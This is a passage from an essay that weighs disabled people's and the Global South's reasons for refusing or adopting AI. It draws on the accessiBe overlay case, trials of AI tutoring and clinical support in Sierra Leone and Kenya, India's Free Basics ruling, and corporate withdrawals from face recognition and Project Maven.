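In *Crip Technoscience Manifesto*, Aimi Hamraie and Kelly Fritsch (2019) reclaim the insult "crip" for people who regard disability as a desirable part of the world and refuse to blend in. They use *crip technoscience* to mean the ways such people invent, alter and take apart technology themselves. They contrast it with the usual arrangement, in which experts design for disabled people and treat them as clients.

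Hamraie and Fritsch describe how the disabled engineer Ralf Hotchkiss, looking for better wheelchair designs in Nicaragua in the 1980s, met four young men who shared a single wheelchair. They had ridden it so hard that it broke in 20 places, and had welded it back together stronger than before. Hotchkiss began working with them, and his organisation later developed cheap wheelchairs that people can maintain for a lifetime. Hamraie and Fritsch also mention blind parents who sew bells onto their children's clothes, and activists who poured their own kerb ramps out of bags of cement.

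In Hamraie and Fritsch's account, disabled people also refuse technology. They reject devices that hurt, expensive medical equipment, and gadgets meant mainly to make other people more comfortable. Hamraie and Fritsch insist that technological interventions are "not compulsory".

Hamraie and Fritsch's argument gives less support to a blanket refusal of AI than one might expect. They accept that many of the technologies disabled people rely on came out of military research, colonialism and environmental destruction, but still think technology can serve disability justice. Morris thought the unethical origins of generative AI should be "the end of any and all conversations" about it, whereas Hamraie and Fritsch would presumably ask what disabled people could do with it. Nicole, the blind designer who gets visual prototypes from a chatbot, looks very much like the disabled makers they describe.

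But she has less control over her tool than the four men in Nicaragua had over theirs. When Be My Eyes began hiding faces, Jonathan Mosen could complain to a newspaper, but he couldn't change the app himself. Someone with the right skills can modify an AI model that its makers have released for download, but few people, disabled or not, have those skills.

### The widget that promised to fix websites

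Website overlays are the clearest case of disabled people opposing an AI product sold for their benefit. An overlay is software that a website's owner adds, usually with a line or two of code, to correct accessibility problems automatically. For example, if a button has no label, a blind visitor using a screen reader can't tell what it does, so the overlay tries to infer its purpose.

The company accessiBe claimed that its overlay, accessWidget, could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard. According to Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims*, many businesses bought automated tools because they were inexpensive, even though advocacy groups insisted that the tools didn't work.

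Blind people could find overlays worse than useless, because the software may interfere with the screen reader they already know how to use. Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, lists some of the press coverage. In 2021 Forbes reported that the National Federation of the Blind, the largest American advocacy group of blind people, had banned accessiBe from its national convention. In 2022 the New York Times ran a headline saying that for blind internet users "the Fix Can Be Worse Than the Flaws".

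In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused accessiBe of misrepresenting what its AI could do. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Misleading Artificial Intelligence Claims by Marketer of Website Accessibility Widget* (2025), the FTC also alleged that the company had paid for reviews that looked independent. The company agreed to pay $1 million. The final order, which the FTC approved by three votes to none in April, barred accessiBe from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant unless it has evidence.

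The order is a settlement over what accessiBe told its customers. The FTC did not rule that overlays harm blind people or stop the company from selling overlays. The case that overlays do harm rests more on the testimony of disabled users and the organisations that represent them than on the order. The FTC's 2025 letters to members of the public summarise comments from the National Federation of the Blind, which supported the action, and from a firm called Accessible Web. The firm argued that an ineffective product can create new barriers, and that a website owner who has installed one will take longer to get something better. Accessible Web had a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is sound.

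Overlays show how the deprivation objection can fail even when disabled people's need is real. Blind people need websites they can use, but owners could meet that need by fixing their sites, and an overlay gave owners an excuse not to. Refusing to buy one therefore deprived blind visitors of very little and might have helped them.

This doesn't apply to all AI. A blind person chooses to use Be My AI and can delete it if it is no good. But a website's owner chooses an overlay and blind visitors have to put up with it, so a bad one can sell for years without pleasing the people it is supposed to help. AI may well get better at repairing websites, but as long as owners choose the software, they may still prefer whatever is cheapest.

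Andrea Puglisi and Anna Boutin-Cooper are similarly suspicious of generative AI as a whole. In their zine (a small homemade magazine), *Disability, Technoethics, and Power* (Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper, 2026), they note that companies market AI as a great benefit to disabled and neurodivergent people, for instance because it can produce outlines and timetables for tasks that drain them. They acknowledge that such help could be valuable. But private companies make most of the decisions about AI, with little input from the communities they claim to serve. Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper want the public to help decide whether to adopt AI and how to govern it, and they ask whether readers are prepared to "refuse systems of harm".

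They also argue that the supposed benefits of generative AI are "not actually benefitting anyone, disabled or not". This is much too strong, given how Nicole and Thomas use the technology. It is also hard to reconcile with the demand for participation, because some disabled people would vote to keep AI if they had a say in how it is used.

### Who speaks for disabled users?

Disabled Americans view AI more negatively than nondisabled ones on average, yet most of the people in Johnson and colleagues' focus groups used it. Harstone acknowledges that some disabled people support AI, but says they are very much a minority among those she has talked to. Even people with the same condition can need opposite things. Hamraie points out that remote learning helps some chronically ill people and gives others migraines, and that it can do both to the same person. So neither NaNoWriMo nor its critics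 could truthfully say what disabled writers as a group want.

One answer is to let each disabled person decide. This works well for a tool that someone can start or stop using without affecting anyone else. It would have been enough for NaNoWriMo, because Sam and Lex could have used chatbots and the Boss Rush writer could have refused them without any need for accusations of ableism.

Leaving the decision to individuals works less well when one person's choice changes what is available to others. Suppose a college pays a captioner $30,000 a year to transcribe lectures for ten deaf students, which comes to $3,000 each. Seven of them find free automatic captions good enough and more convenient. The captioner now costs $10,000 for each of the three who still need her, perhaps because their classes are full of technical terms that the software garbles, and the college may let her go. All seven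 made a reasonable choice, but it could leave the other three with captions they can't follow. (Bad automatic captions are common enough to have a nickname, "craptions", which The Good Robot's *Meryl Alper on 'Craptions', Assistive Technologies* (2022) discusses.) The college could prevent this by promising to keep the captioner for anyone who asks.

Individual choice also cannot settle cases where someone else selects the tool, as with overlays, or where the tool affects strangers, as with glasses that recognise faces. A company deciding whether to build a tool has to make one decision for everybody.

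Disabled people's organisations are obvious groups to turn to for decisions like these. Disabled people run them, unlike charities that provide services to disabled people. The National Federation of the Blind could act against accessiBe in ways that a single blind shopper could not, including shutting the company out of a convention where it might have met customers. Blind people also shared an interest in the matter because they all had to use the same websites.

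Consulting such an organisation is not the same as letting it decide. Jackson and colleagues complain that companies thank disabled people for their "feedback" and then do as they like. They are wary of titles such as "user-expert", which tend to come without pay or power. An organisation that is supposed to lead a decision needs to be able to stop the project, and its members need to be paid for their time.

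Even with that power, an organisation may represent some disabled people badly. A blind people's organisation has no special knowledge of what autistic or deaf people need. People too ill or busy to attend meetings have less influence, and they may be the ones who most want a machine to write their emails. An organisation may also depend on donations from the companies it is judging. And some decisions shouldn't be left to a majority. If most members of an autistic people's group voted against AI writing tools, that would be a good reason for an employer not to impose them, but a poor reason to take Sam's away.

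Another approach is to put less weight on who is speaking and test the technology against the human or low-tech support it might replace. Testers would compare the vibrating shoe with a white cane, the overlay with a properly built website, and automatic captions with a human captioner. Companies prefer to compare their products with no support at all, because almost any product does better than that. A trial in which blind people walked the same route with the shoe and with a cane could have saved several teams of inventors a lot of wasted effort.

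Somebody still has to decide what the tests should measure, and disabled people may disagree about that as well. If a trial counted only errors, researchers might conclude that Kim should get help from a person, although she prefers not to depend on one. Averages can also hide the people who matter most. If automatic captions suit seven students out of ten, the average result may look good while the other three fail their courses. AI models also change so quickly that a careful trial may be out of date by the time people read the results.

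The comparison can also mislead when the human support exists only in theory. Amy turned to AI transcripts because her school didn't provide any. A trial might well have found that a human captioner was better, and the school could then have cited the result to discourage AI captions without hiring anyone. The comparison is fair to Amy only if someone is willing to pay the captioner.

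## Whether AI pessimism is a luxury of rich countries

Amy used AI transcripts because her school provided no others, and many people in poorer countries are in a similar position. They live hours from a doctor, or their children's schools have too few qualified teachers, and nobody is likely to pay for the human help that critics of AI would prefer. Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, thinks Western critics overlook these people, and argues that pessimism about technology is a privilege.

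### Arora's rational optimists

*The privilege of pessimism* (Arora, 2025) argues that people in the West suffer from "pessimism paralysis", a despair about everything digital, while young people in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) have come online with cheap phones and are hopeful about what they find. "Pessimism is a privilege", Arora writes, "for those who can afford to live with despair."

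She bases this on about twenty years of fieldwork, much of it in India's smaller towns and among refugees. On a podcast from the Global Development Institute at the University of Manchester, she described young people who made a living selling pickles to emigrants on TikTok. Governments and companies had ignored them, and everyone expected them to become farmers or cleaners like their parents. *'Fear is a privilege'* (Abdelsattar, 2025), an interview for the news site Ahram Online, includes more of her examples, among them single mothers in the Philippines who make short films with AI while their children sleep.

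Arora rejects two common explanations for this hope. One is that people in poorer countries will become pessimistic too once they catch up with the West, but she points out that China and India are already ahead of it in some digital services. The other is that they are naive. She replies that they know the risks better than Western academics do, because they suffer more of the harm. In her view, they are hopeful because they compare AI with what they already have.

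Some people have very little support without AI. In D+C's *Why the Global South can't afford tech pessimism*, Arora describes women in Afghanistan, whom the Taliban have shut out of education and public life, and who use chatbots for study and conversation. She also mentions children whose parents can't help with homework or pay for a tutor. She accepts that AI tools make things up, but makes the deprivation objection that "it is better than having no support at all".

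She calls this attitude *rational optimism*, and uses the phrase in two senses. She described it to Abdelsattar as optimism that takes account of the risks. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Flipping the Narrative*, she says people in poorer countries are rational optimists because they have "no choice but to be hopeful" if they want control of their future. Wanting that control is a good reason to act hopefully, but it isn't evidence that things will go well.

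Arora concedes a lot to the critics. She thinks a few companies have far too much power and nobody can properly hold them to account. She calls Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises in return for money, deeply unethical. She also says that many women stay offline because of deepfake pornography and misogyny, and that their reluctance is rational. This last concession is awkward for her slogan, because these women are refusing a technology and she doesn't think they are privileged.

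She wants to reform the companies from inside as well as outside. Her lab is working with Google on a procedure for dealing with deepfake abuse and with Adobe on how AI depicts people from the Global South. This work gives her practical knowledge that many critics lack, and a reason to hope that companies can be reformed. She admits that such incentives have affected her own research. Early in her career, funders wanted proof that children were using public computer kiosks to learn subjects like chemistry. The children were mostly playing games, and she and her colleagues left that out. She thinks academics now similarly leave out evidence of enjoyment because it doesn't fit their theories of oppression.

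"Pessimism is a privilege" can mean that privileged people are more pessimistic, or that they lose less if they are wrong. The second claim is harder to dismiss. If a professor in Amsterdam persuades a foundation not to fund an AI tutor in rural India, and the tutor would have worked, the professor loses nothing. That is a reason for her to be careful, but it doesn't make her mistaken.

### Who is optimistic about AI

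Surveys can test whether privileged people are more pessimistic about AI. A 2024 poll by Ipsos, a market research company, fits Arora's account well. More than three quarters of respondents in China, Indonesia and Thailand thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In Canada, the United States and the Netherlands, no more than 40% did.

The Pew Research Center found a less consistent pattern when it surveyed adults in 25 countries in spring 2025. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but so were 48% of Brazilians. In South Korea, which is much richer than Brazil, only 16% were. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned, while a larger share were equally concerned and excited.

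The two polls asked different questions and reached different people. Ipsos polls online and warns that its samples in several poorer countries are more urban, better educated and better off than the general population. Some of the optimism it found may therefore come from people who are doing fairly well.

Even a clear gap between countries would not show that poverty makes people hopeful about AI. Arora herself notes that Americans and Europeans are older on average, and young people may be keener on new technology everywhere. Comparing countries also doesn't show how rich and poor people differ within each one. In the United States, people who refuse AI are more likely than users to be poor.

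People's optimism about AI is good evidence of what they want. Someone who wants a tutor and can't get one is missing something she values, and it is presumptuous for a campaigner to assume she secretly agrees with him. But her optimism is much weaker evidence that the tutor would help her. In Pew's survey, only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans. Many of the remaining respondents were therefore giving an opinion on something they hardly knew.

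Arora's interviewees had at least used the tools. But people who succeed online are easier to find there than people who tried and gave up, and even experienced users can misjudge what a tool does for them. Trials in Sierra Leone and Kenya give a better idea of who benefits.

### An AI tutor in Sierra Leone

Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in the countryside, and fewer than two thirds of students finish junior secondary school. If an AI tutor is better than no tutor, it ought to help there.

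Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial that the company ran with Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for children who are learning the least. The trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 maths classrooms at 12 government-supported schools. Google and Fab AI randomly assigned half the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a feature of the Gemini chatbot that mostly asks students questions instead of giving them answers. The other classrooms carried on as usual.

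For eight weeks, classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons. The teacher introduced the topic and wrote the opening prompts. Pairs of students then worked through the topic on a shared tablet or computer, and afterwards the class discussed what they had learned. A field monitor at each school charged the devices and fixed technical problems.

On average, students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others by the end, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google equates this gain, made in a couple of months, with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That comparison implies that a typical year adds only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, so it reflects how little students learn in a normal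 year as much as it reflects Gemini's effect.

Stronger students gained the most. In Google's statistical model, the estimated gain is

gain = 0.25 + 0.195 × starting score

where the starting score is in standard deviations and zero is close to the average. A student who started at +1 would gain about 0.45, and a student who started at −1 would gain about 0.06. At roughly −1.3 the estimate reaches zero. Few students started that far behind, and a straight line is an unreliable guide to the extremes, but the students who most needed help clearly got less of it.

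The results by grade are more worrying. In an appendix, Google reports that grade 7 students did slightly worse with Gemini than without it, by 0.078 standard deviations, while grade 8 students gained about 0.35. The trial had only 16 grade 7 classrooms, so the loss may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the younger students gained. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, mentions the gap between stronger and weaker students but not the one between grades.

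Google suspects that poor reading, among other things, holds weak students back. In its own data, though, weak readers gained about as much as strong ones, so the cause remains unclear. Teachers in every school said their students were excited about Gemini, and some children rushed to class, but this excitement apparently was not a sign of which students were learning more.

The trial tested AI together with tablets and exercises in pairs, which ordinary classrooms didn't have, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the AI, or whether the same money would have done more if the schools had spent it on textbooks or another teacher. The guided mode alone may not be enough. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes another randomised experiment in which students with either guided or unrestricted AI did no better on an exam than students without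 AI.

Google had an obvious interest in a good result. Google.org, its charitable arm, supported the trial, as did the Gates Foundation. As a precaution, Google and Fab AI registered the analysis plan in advance, and an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, designed the tests and scored them without knowing which classrooms had used Gemini. Google also published the unflattering figures, though they are in the appendix.

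### AI advice for clinicians in Nairobi

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has given some of them AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

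AI Consult runs in the background while the clinician types patient notes. Each time she finishes an important part, such as the diagnosis, the model checks it and shows a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice she can ignore, and red means she has to read a warning before going on, though she still makes every decision herself.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how a yellow alert from the tool prompted clinical officer Vyonne Njeri to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have sent him home without the alert.

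Staff of Penda and OpenAI published the first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). It compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. All the clinicians who answered a survey said the tool had improved their care, and 75% said the effect was substantial. But when staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance.

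Researchers at a Kenyan medical research programme then led a more rigorous trial. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for two weeks. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died.

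Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, but these raw figures don't account for the two groups having very different numbers of patients at some clinics. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, though anything from 45% lower to 8% higher was consistent with the data. Michigan Public reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which is true only of the adjusted figure. Either way, the trial did not find a reliable benefit to patients' health.

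The trial doesn't rule out a benefit either. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, which leaves little room for improvement. A panel of Kenyan family doctors also judged the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes to be better.

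Clinicians may not have acted on some of the AI's good advice. The panel rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians followed the advice completely in only about a fifth of cases. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were justified only 28% of the time.

The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower in the AI group, so a clinic might reasonably keep the tool even if it makes no difference to health. But if a campaigner had kept AI Consult out of Penda's clinics, patients would have lost much less than the clinicians' enthusiasm suggests.

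Penda's patients were also not the people with the fewest alternatives. Before it used large language models, Penda had introduced simple rule-based reminders, along with other improvements. Within a year, its clinicians' adherence to medical guidelines had risen from 40%, the national level, to over 90%. Agweyu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that AI might help more in worse clinics. But AI Consult relies on electronic records, and Korom and colleagues say its success depended on encouraging clinicians to use it. A struggling rural clinic may have neither electronic records nor the staff to provide that encouragement. The trial also didn't include people who never reach a clinic.

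The Gates Foundation funded the randomised trial, and the health nonprofit PATH sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Business advice in Kenya

The clearest evidence that AI can hurt people who start out behind also comes from Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 640 small business owners, in which researchers randomly gave some owners access to a business assistant powered by GPT-4 and tracked the owners' revenues and profits.

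*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, reports that the assistant had no detectable effect on average. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained over 15%.

Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which advice they followed. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a research review, explains that the stronger owners tended to act on suggestions specific to their business, while the weaker ones tended to follow generic recommendations. Foundations and university bodies paid for most of the study, and none of its listed funders makes AI models.

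A rise in average income can hide losses among poorer people. Suppose a struggling shopkeeper earns $100 a month and a successful one earns $300 (both figures are invented). If AI lowers the first income by 10% and raises the second by 15%, they earn $90 and $345, and their average income rises from $200 to $217.50. Someone could truthfully say that AI had raised the average income of these Kenyan shopkeepers by almost 9%, even though the poorer one was worse off. Anyone who invokes "the under-served" to argue against refusal has to say which of them would benefit.

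Weaker workers do often gain more from AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) cites several studies that found this and treats the Kenyan result as a contrast. *Verified, not generated* (2026) offers the explanation that AI tends to narrow gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when its answers are reliably good. For example, a customer service assistant that had learned from the best agents' conversations helped novices the most. AI tends to widen gaps or do harm when users must decide which of its answers to trust.

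If this is right, it weakens the claim that AI is better than no support. A girl whose parents can't help with her homework also has nobody to tell her when the chatbot is wrong. Like Jay, who couldn't see that his graph made no sense, she needs help partly because she doesn't know the subject well enough to check the answers. Better models will make fewer mistakes for her to miss. But the generic advice the shopkeepers followed may have been sensible for other shops, so even a more capable model would still need details about each shop to give good advice.

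Some poor business owners in the Kenyan experiment gained a good deal from AI, so the results don't justify withholding it from them. But the results are a reason to give the weaker owners extra help, such as an experienced trader who can go through the chatbot's advice with them. That costs more, so an organisation with a tight budget will be tempted to provide only the chatbot.

### Extraction, magical cures and hope

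Even if AI helped everyone who used it, its critics would object to the terms on which poorer countries get it. In *Data Rich*, the journalist Karen Hao (2026) criticises the habit of describing poorer countries as rich in data. She thinks it encourages them to hand over data, minerals and cheap labour in return for being included, much as colonies once handed over raw materials. She sympathises with governments that accept, because they have little else to offer, but thinks they are giving rich countries more power over them.

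Hao wants poorer countries to reject large-scale AI and build small, specialised models instead. Her favourite example is Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit Māori radio station in New Zealand with decades of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language. Few people had the fluency or the time to transcribe them. The station developed its own speech recognition tool, consulted Māori people throughout, and resolved never to give the data to big technology companies.

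This is a direct answer to the deprivation objection because, if it is right, people can refuse the large companies' AI and still have AI. It works very well for transcribing Māori radio but less well for Penda. The clinics' fixed rules were a small, specialised system that greatly improved care for the conditions they covered, but clinicians see everything from rashes to heart defects, and Penda turned to a general model because the rules could not keep up. An Afghan woman who wants to study history and also ask about a pain needs something general too.

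Hao and Arora disagree less than their slogans suggest. Arora praises Lelapa AI, which builds resource-saving tools for African languages, and Sarvam AI, which does similar work in India. She also warns that people will go back to commercial chatbots if public alternatives are hard to use. They mainly disagree about how long people should wait for better models. Hao would have countries turn down the models on offer and build better ones, while Arora would rather improve what people are already using.

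Muhammad Faizan Fakhar (2026), a researcher at a security think tank in Islamabad, criticizes the optimism of political leaders and development agencies, who he says promote AI as a "magical cure" for bad governance, corruption and weak economies. Ethiopia and Pakistan, for instance, have ambitious national plans to use it in schools and hospitals. He argues that such plans often lack budgets and binding rules, and that the data may end up with foreign companies. Ministers' enthusiasm for AI is very different from the hopes of the young people Arora interviews, and it may be a way to avoid the cost of hiring teachers.

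But Fakhar agrees with Arora's main point. He says the Global South cannot risk a backlash against AI, because a backlash comes after a country has had too much AI, and poorer countries have barely had any. He therefore wants them to invest in digital skills, research and independent oversight.

Low AI use in the poorest countries bears on the deprivation objection because most people there lack internet access. Danish (2026), in *AI and the Global South*, a paper for an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, reports that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. The paper cites an estimate that closing the digital divide by 2030 would cost at least $2.6 trillion. About three quarters of people in the poorest countries therefore go without chatbots for reasons unrelated to Western critics, and making those critics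 more optimistic would not be enough to change that.

Refusal also has less to do with pessimism than Arora implies. Anuradha Ganapathy, a doctoral researcher at Manchester who interviewed Arora for the podcast, asked on a university blog whether critique can include hope. She says academics learn to unmask and debunk, and to regard anything more cheerful as naive. She wishes she had learned to imagine alternatives as energetically. She considers the harms of technology companies systematic and doesn't want critics to go easy on them. She mainly opposes *technological determinism*, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path whatever people do, and the solutionism that researchers studying fairness also warn against.

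By that standard, Te Hiku Media's refusal was hopeful. It turned down the big companies because it believed it could build something better, and it did. Someone who reluctantly uses a chatbot because she thinks AI is inevitable is more pessimistic. Arora's argument is strongest against critics who offer only despair, and much weaker against people who refuse one version of a technology because they are working on another.

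### What happened after India stopped Free Basics

In 2016, India's telecoms regulator refused to allow Free Basics, a Facebook service that let people use a limited set of websites without paying for data. Critics said the decision came at the expense of the poor. Facebook had been offering the service, at first under the name Internet.org, through the mobile operator Reliance Communications. The sites included Facebook, which also set the technical conditions for joining.

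Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, compared Free Basics to a public library, which doesn't have every book but still does a lot of good. Indian campaigners replied that it would divide the internet in two, with poor people confined to the part that suited Facebook. They argued for *net neutrality*, the principle that operators should treat all internet traffic alike.

On 8 February 2016 the regulator sided with the campaigners and barred operators from charging different prices for data depending on its content. The rule did not name Free Basics, but it made the service impossible, and Facebook withdrew it from India within days. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on Facebook's board, said it was morally wrong to deny the world's poorest people free access to part of the internet when they had none. (He also suggested that anti-colonialism had been bad for India's economy, and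 apologised for that soon afterwards.)

In September of the same year, a new operator, Jio, launched a 4G network across India. It gave customers free data for months and then charged very little, so other operators had to cut their prices. By the regulator's figures, the average price of a gigabyte fell from more than 200 rupees in 2015 to about 12 in 2018. Arora told Abdelsattar that data in India, once prohibitively expensive, is now among the cheapest in the world, and that this has brought millions of people online. They could use the whole internet, which Free Basics would not have allowed.

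Cheap data came from Jio rather than from the rule, so it doesn't show that the regulator was right and Andreessen was wrong. Jio's parent company, Reliance Industries, had acquired the rights to radio spectrum in 2010 and spent years and a great deal of money building the network. It would almost certainly have launched Jio whatever happened to Free Basics. Facebook's partner, Reliance Communications, was a separate company run by the brother of the man behind Jio. At most, the rule left room for something better, since operators could still give away data that worked for every website.

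How much poor Indians lost because of the rule therefore depended on what else they could get. Someone with a 4G phone waited about seven months and then had something far better than Free Basics. Someone who could afford only a basic phone had to wait longer, because Jio's network didn't work with old handsets and its own cheap phone came out only in 2017. If Jio had never launched, or had charged as much as its rivals did in 2015, many people might have gone without even a limited internet for years. Andreessen's complaint would then look much stronger, even though the regulator would have made the same decision for the same reasons.

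It is fairer to judge the regulator by what it had reason to expect in February 2016 than by Jio's success, which nobody could have fully predicted. India had several competing operators and a large new network under construction, so it was reasonable to think that prices would fall. In a country with one operator and no prospect of another, the same rule would have put poor people's access at much greater risk.

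The same test has different results for the people in this section. Penda's patients already had trained clinicians and a good system of reminders, so they would have lost little without AI Consult. The students in Sierra Leone had teachers, but too few, and a campaigner who wanted to keep Gemini out of their schools would owe them an explanation of where more teachers would come from. An Afghan woman whom the Taliban have barred from studying has the least to fall back on, and no better replacement would be coming if a company withdrew her chatbot on principle.

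## Whether refusing leaves the work to less scrupulous builders

After India's regulator stopped Free Basics, many people soon had something better. According to the ceding objection, refusal usually leaves people worse off, because a careless company builds what a careful one declined to build. On this view, the careful company avoids doing wrong itself while everyone else suffers the consequences.

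Builders who reject refusal often argue that if they don't do the work, someone else will. Even if that is true, it may not be a good reason to build.

### The replacement calculation

Suppose a careful builder's product would do 4 units of harm and a careless rival's would do 10. These figures are invented, and they count only harm, not what people lose when a useful product arrives late. If the careful builder refuses and the rival enters with probability p, the expected harm is 10p.

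If the careful builder goes ahead, its own product does 4 units of harm, but it also displaces a share d of the rival's work. The expected harm is then

4 + 10p(1 − d)

This is less than 10p only when 10pd is more than 4, or in other words when p × d is more than 0.4.

| p (chance the rival enters) | d (share of its work displaced) | Harm if the careful builder refuses | Harm if it builds |
|---|---|---|---|
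| 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 13 |

If the rival has a 60% chance of entering and the careful builder would take 60% of the rival's work (p = d = 0.6), refusing still does slightly less harm than building. If the rival is certain to enter but would lose only a tenth of its work, building is a bad mistake because it mostly adds a second harmful product to the first.

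The threshold is 0.4 because 4 is 40% of 10. If the careful product did only 1 unit of harm, p × d would only need to exceed 0.1, and building would often be right. If it did 9, the threshold would be 0.9. A builder that is no more careful than its rivals can't use the argument, because its threshold would be at least 1 and p × d can't exceed 1.

People who raise the objection usually assume that p and d are both near 1, probably because they are thinking of a job vacancy. If one applicant turns down a post as a hangman, someone else will take it, and if she accepts, that person can't. Hiring her doesn't add to the number of hangings. But most technology companies don't compete for a single post. Two can sell similar products to different customers, and a respectable new seller may attract customers who would never have bought from the old one.

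Both numbers are also rarely high at once. If a dozen companies are eager to do the work, p is close to 1, but one more company will take little business from any of them. If there is only one possible rival, a careful builder might displace it completely, but then p depends on whether that company wants to enter. The main exception is a contract with many bidders and one winner, which is common in government work.

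### Three companies stop selling face recognition to the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three American companies limited their sales of face recognition over four days. IBM told Congress it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon barred the police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year to give Congress time to write rules. Microsoft said it did not sell face recognition to American police departments and would not start until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

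Other companies were already selling facial recognition to the police before the withdrawals. Police forces mostly bought from specialists such as NEC and Idemia, and many had begun using Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from websites without asking the people in them. Clearview's chief executive responded to the withdrawals by saying that his company would carry on, and in 2023 he told the BBC that American police had used Clearview for nearly a million searches. Amazon had few known police customers, and the best known, a sheriff's office in Oregon, stopped using Rekognition.

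So p was about 1, but d was small. Critics were right that the police would get face recognition anyway, but it didn't follow that Amazon should have kept selling it, because Amazon had taken very little business from Clearview.

It is also doubtful that the companies that withdrew were the careful ones. A 2019 study had found that Amazon's Rekognition software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women about a third of the time, and almost never made that mistake with lighter-skinned men. Amazon disputed the study, but had not entered Rekognition in the US government's accuracy tests, in which NEC did very well. Clearview was much less scrupulous than Amazon about where it got its photographs. A company can be worse than another about consent but better about accuracy, so anyone putting a number on "less scrupulous" needs to define it first.

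The law changed a little, but the companies caused little of the change. Congress passed no rules during the year Amazon's ban was meant to last, and Amazon extended the ban indefinitely. Boston banned its own departments from using face recognition two weeks after the companies' announcements, and Portland and Minneapolis followed. But San Francisco had done so a year earlier, and the protests were also pushing cities toward bans. Virginia restricted local police use of face recognition in 2021 and relaxed the restriction in 2022. Detroit agreed in 2024 not to arrest people based on a face match alone, after a man its officers had wrongly arrested sued the city.

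IBM's withdrawal was also narrower than it sounded. In 2023 it won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics system for the British government, including face matching for the police. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was neither general-purpose nor for mass surveillance.

### Google leaves Project Maven

Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017, used machine learning to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. When Google's part in it became public in 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter demanding that the company get out of "the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

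This was close to the hangman's vacancy, because the Pentagon had money and a choice of contractors, and it would not have paid two of them to do the same work. Other companies carried on, and Palantir, a data analysis company whose chief executive had criticised Google for leaving, took over a central role. In 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

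With p and d both near 1, the ceding objection depends on how much less harm Google would have done than Palantir. Google's engineers might have made fewer errors, or insisted on limits that Palantir did not. But the Pentagon decided what the software was for, and a contractor that objected to a new use could probably have done little but leave, as Google did. The employees also objected to the purpose of the work, which careful engineering would not have changed. Someone who opposes drone strikes may even think an accurate targeting tool is worse than an inaccurate one, because commanders will use it more. Palantir was more willing than Google to do the work, but nobody has shown that it did more harm than Google would have done at the same task.

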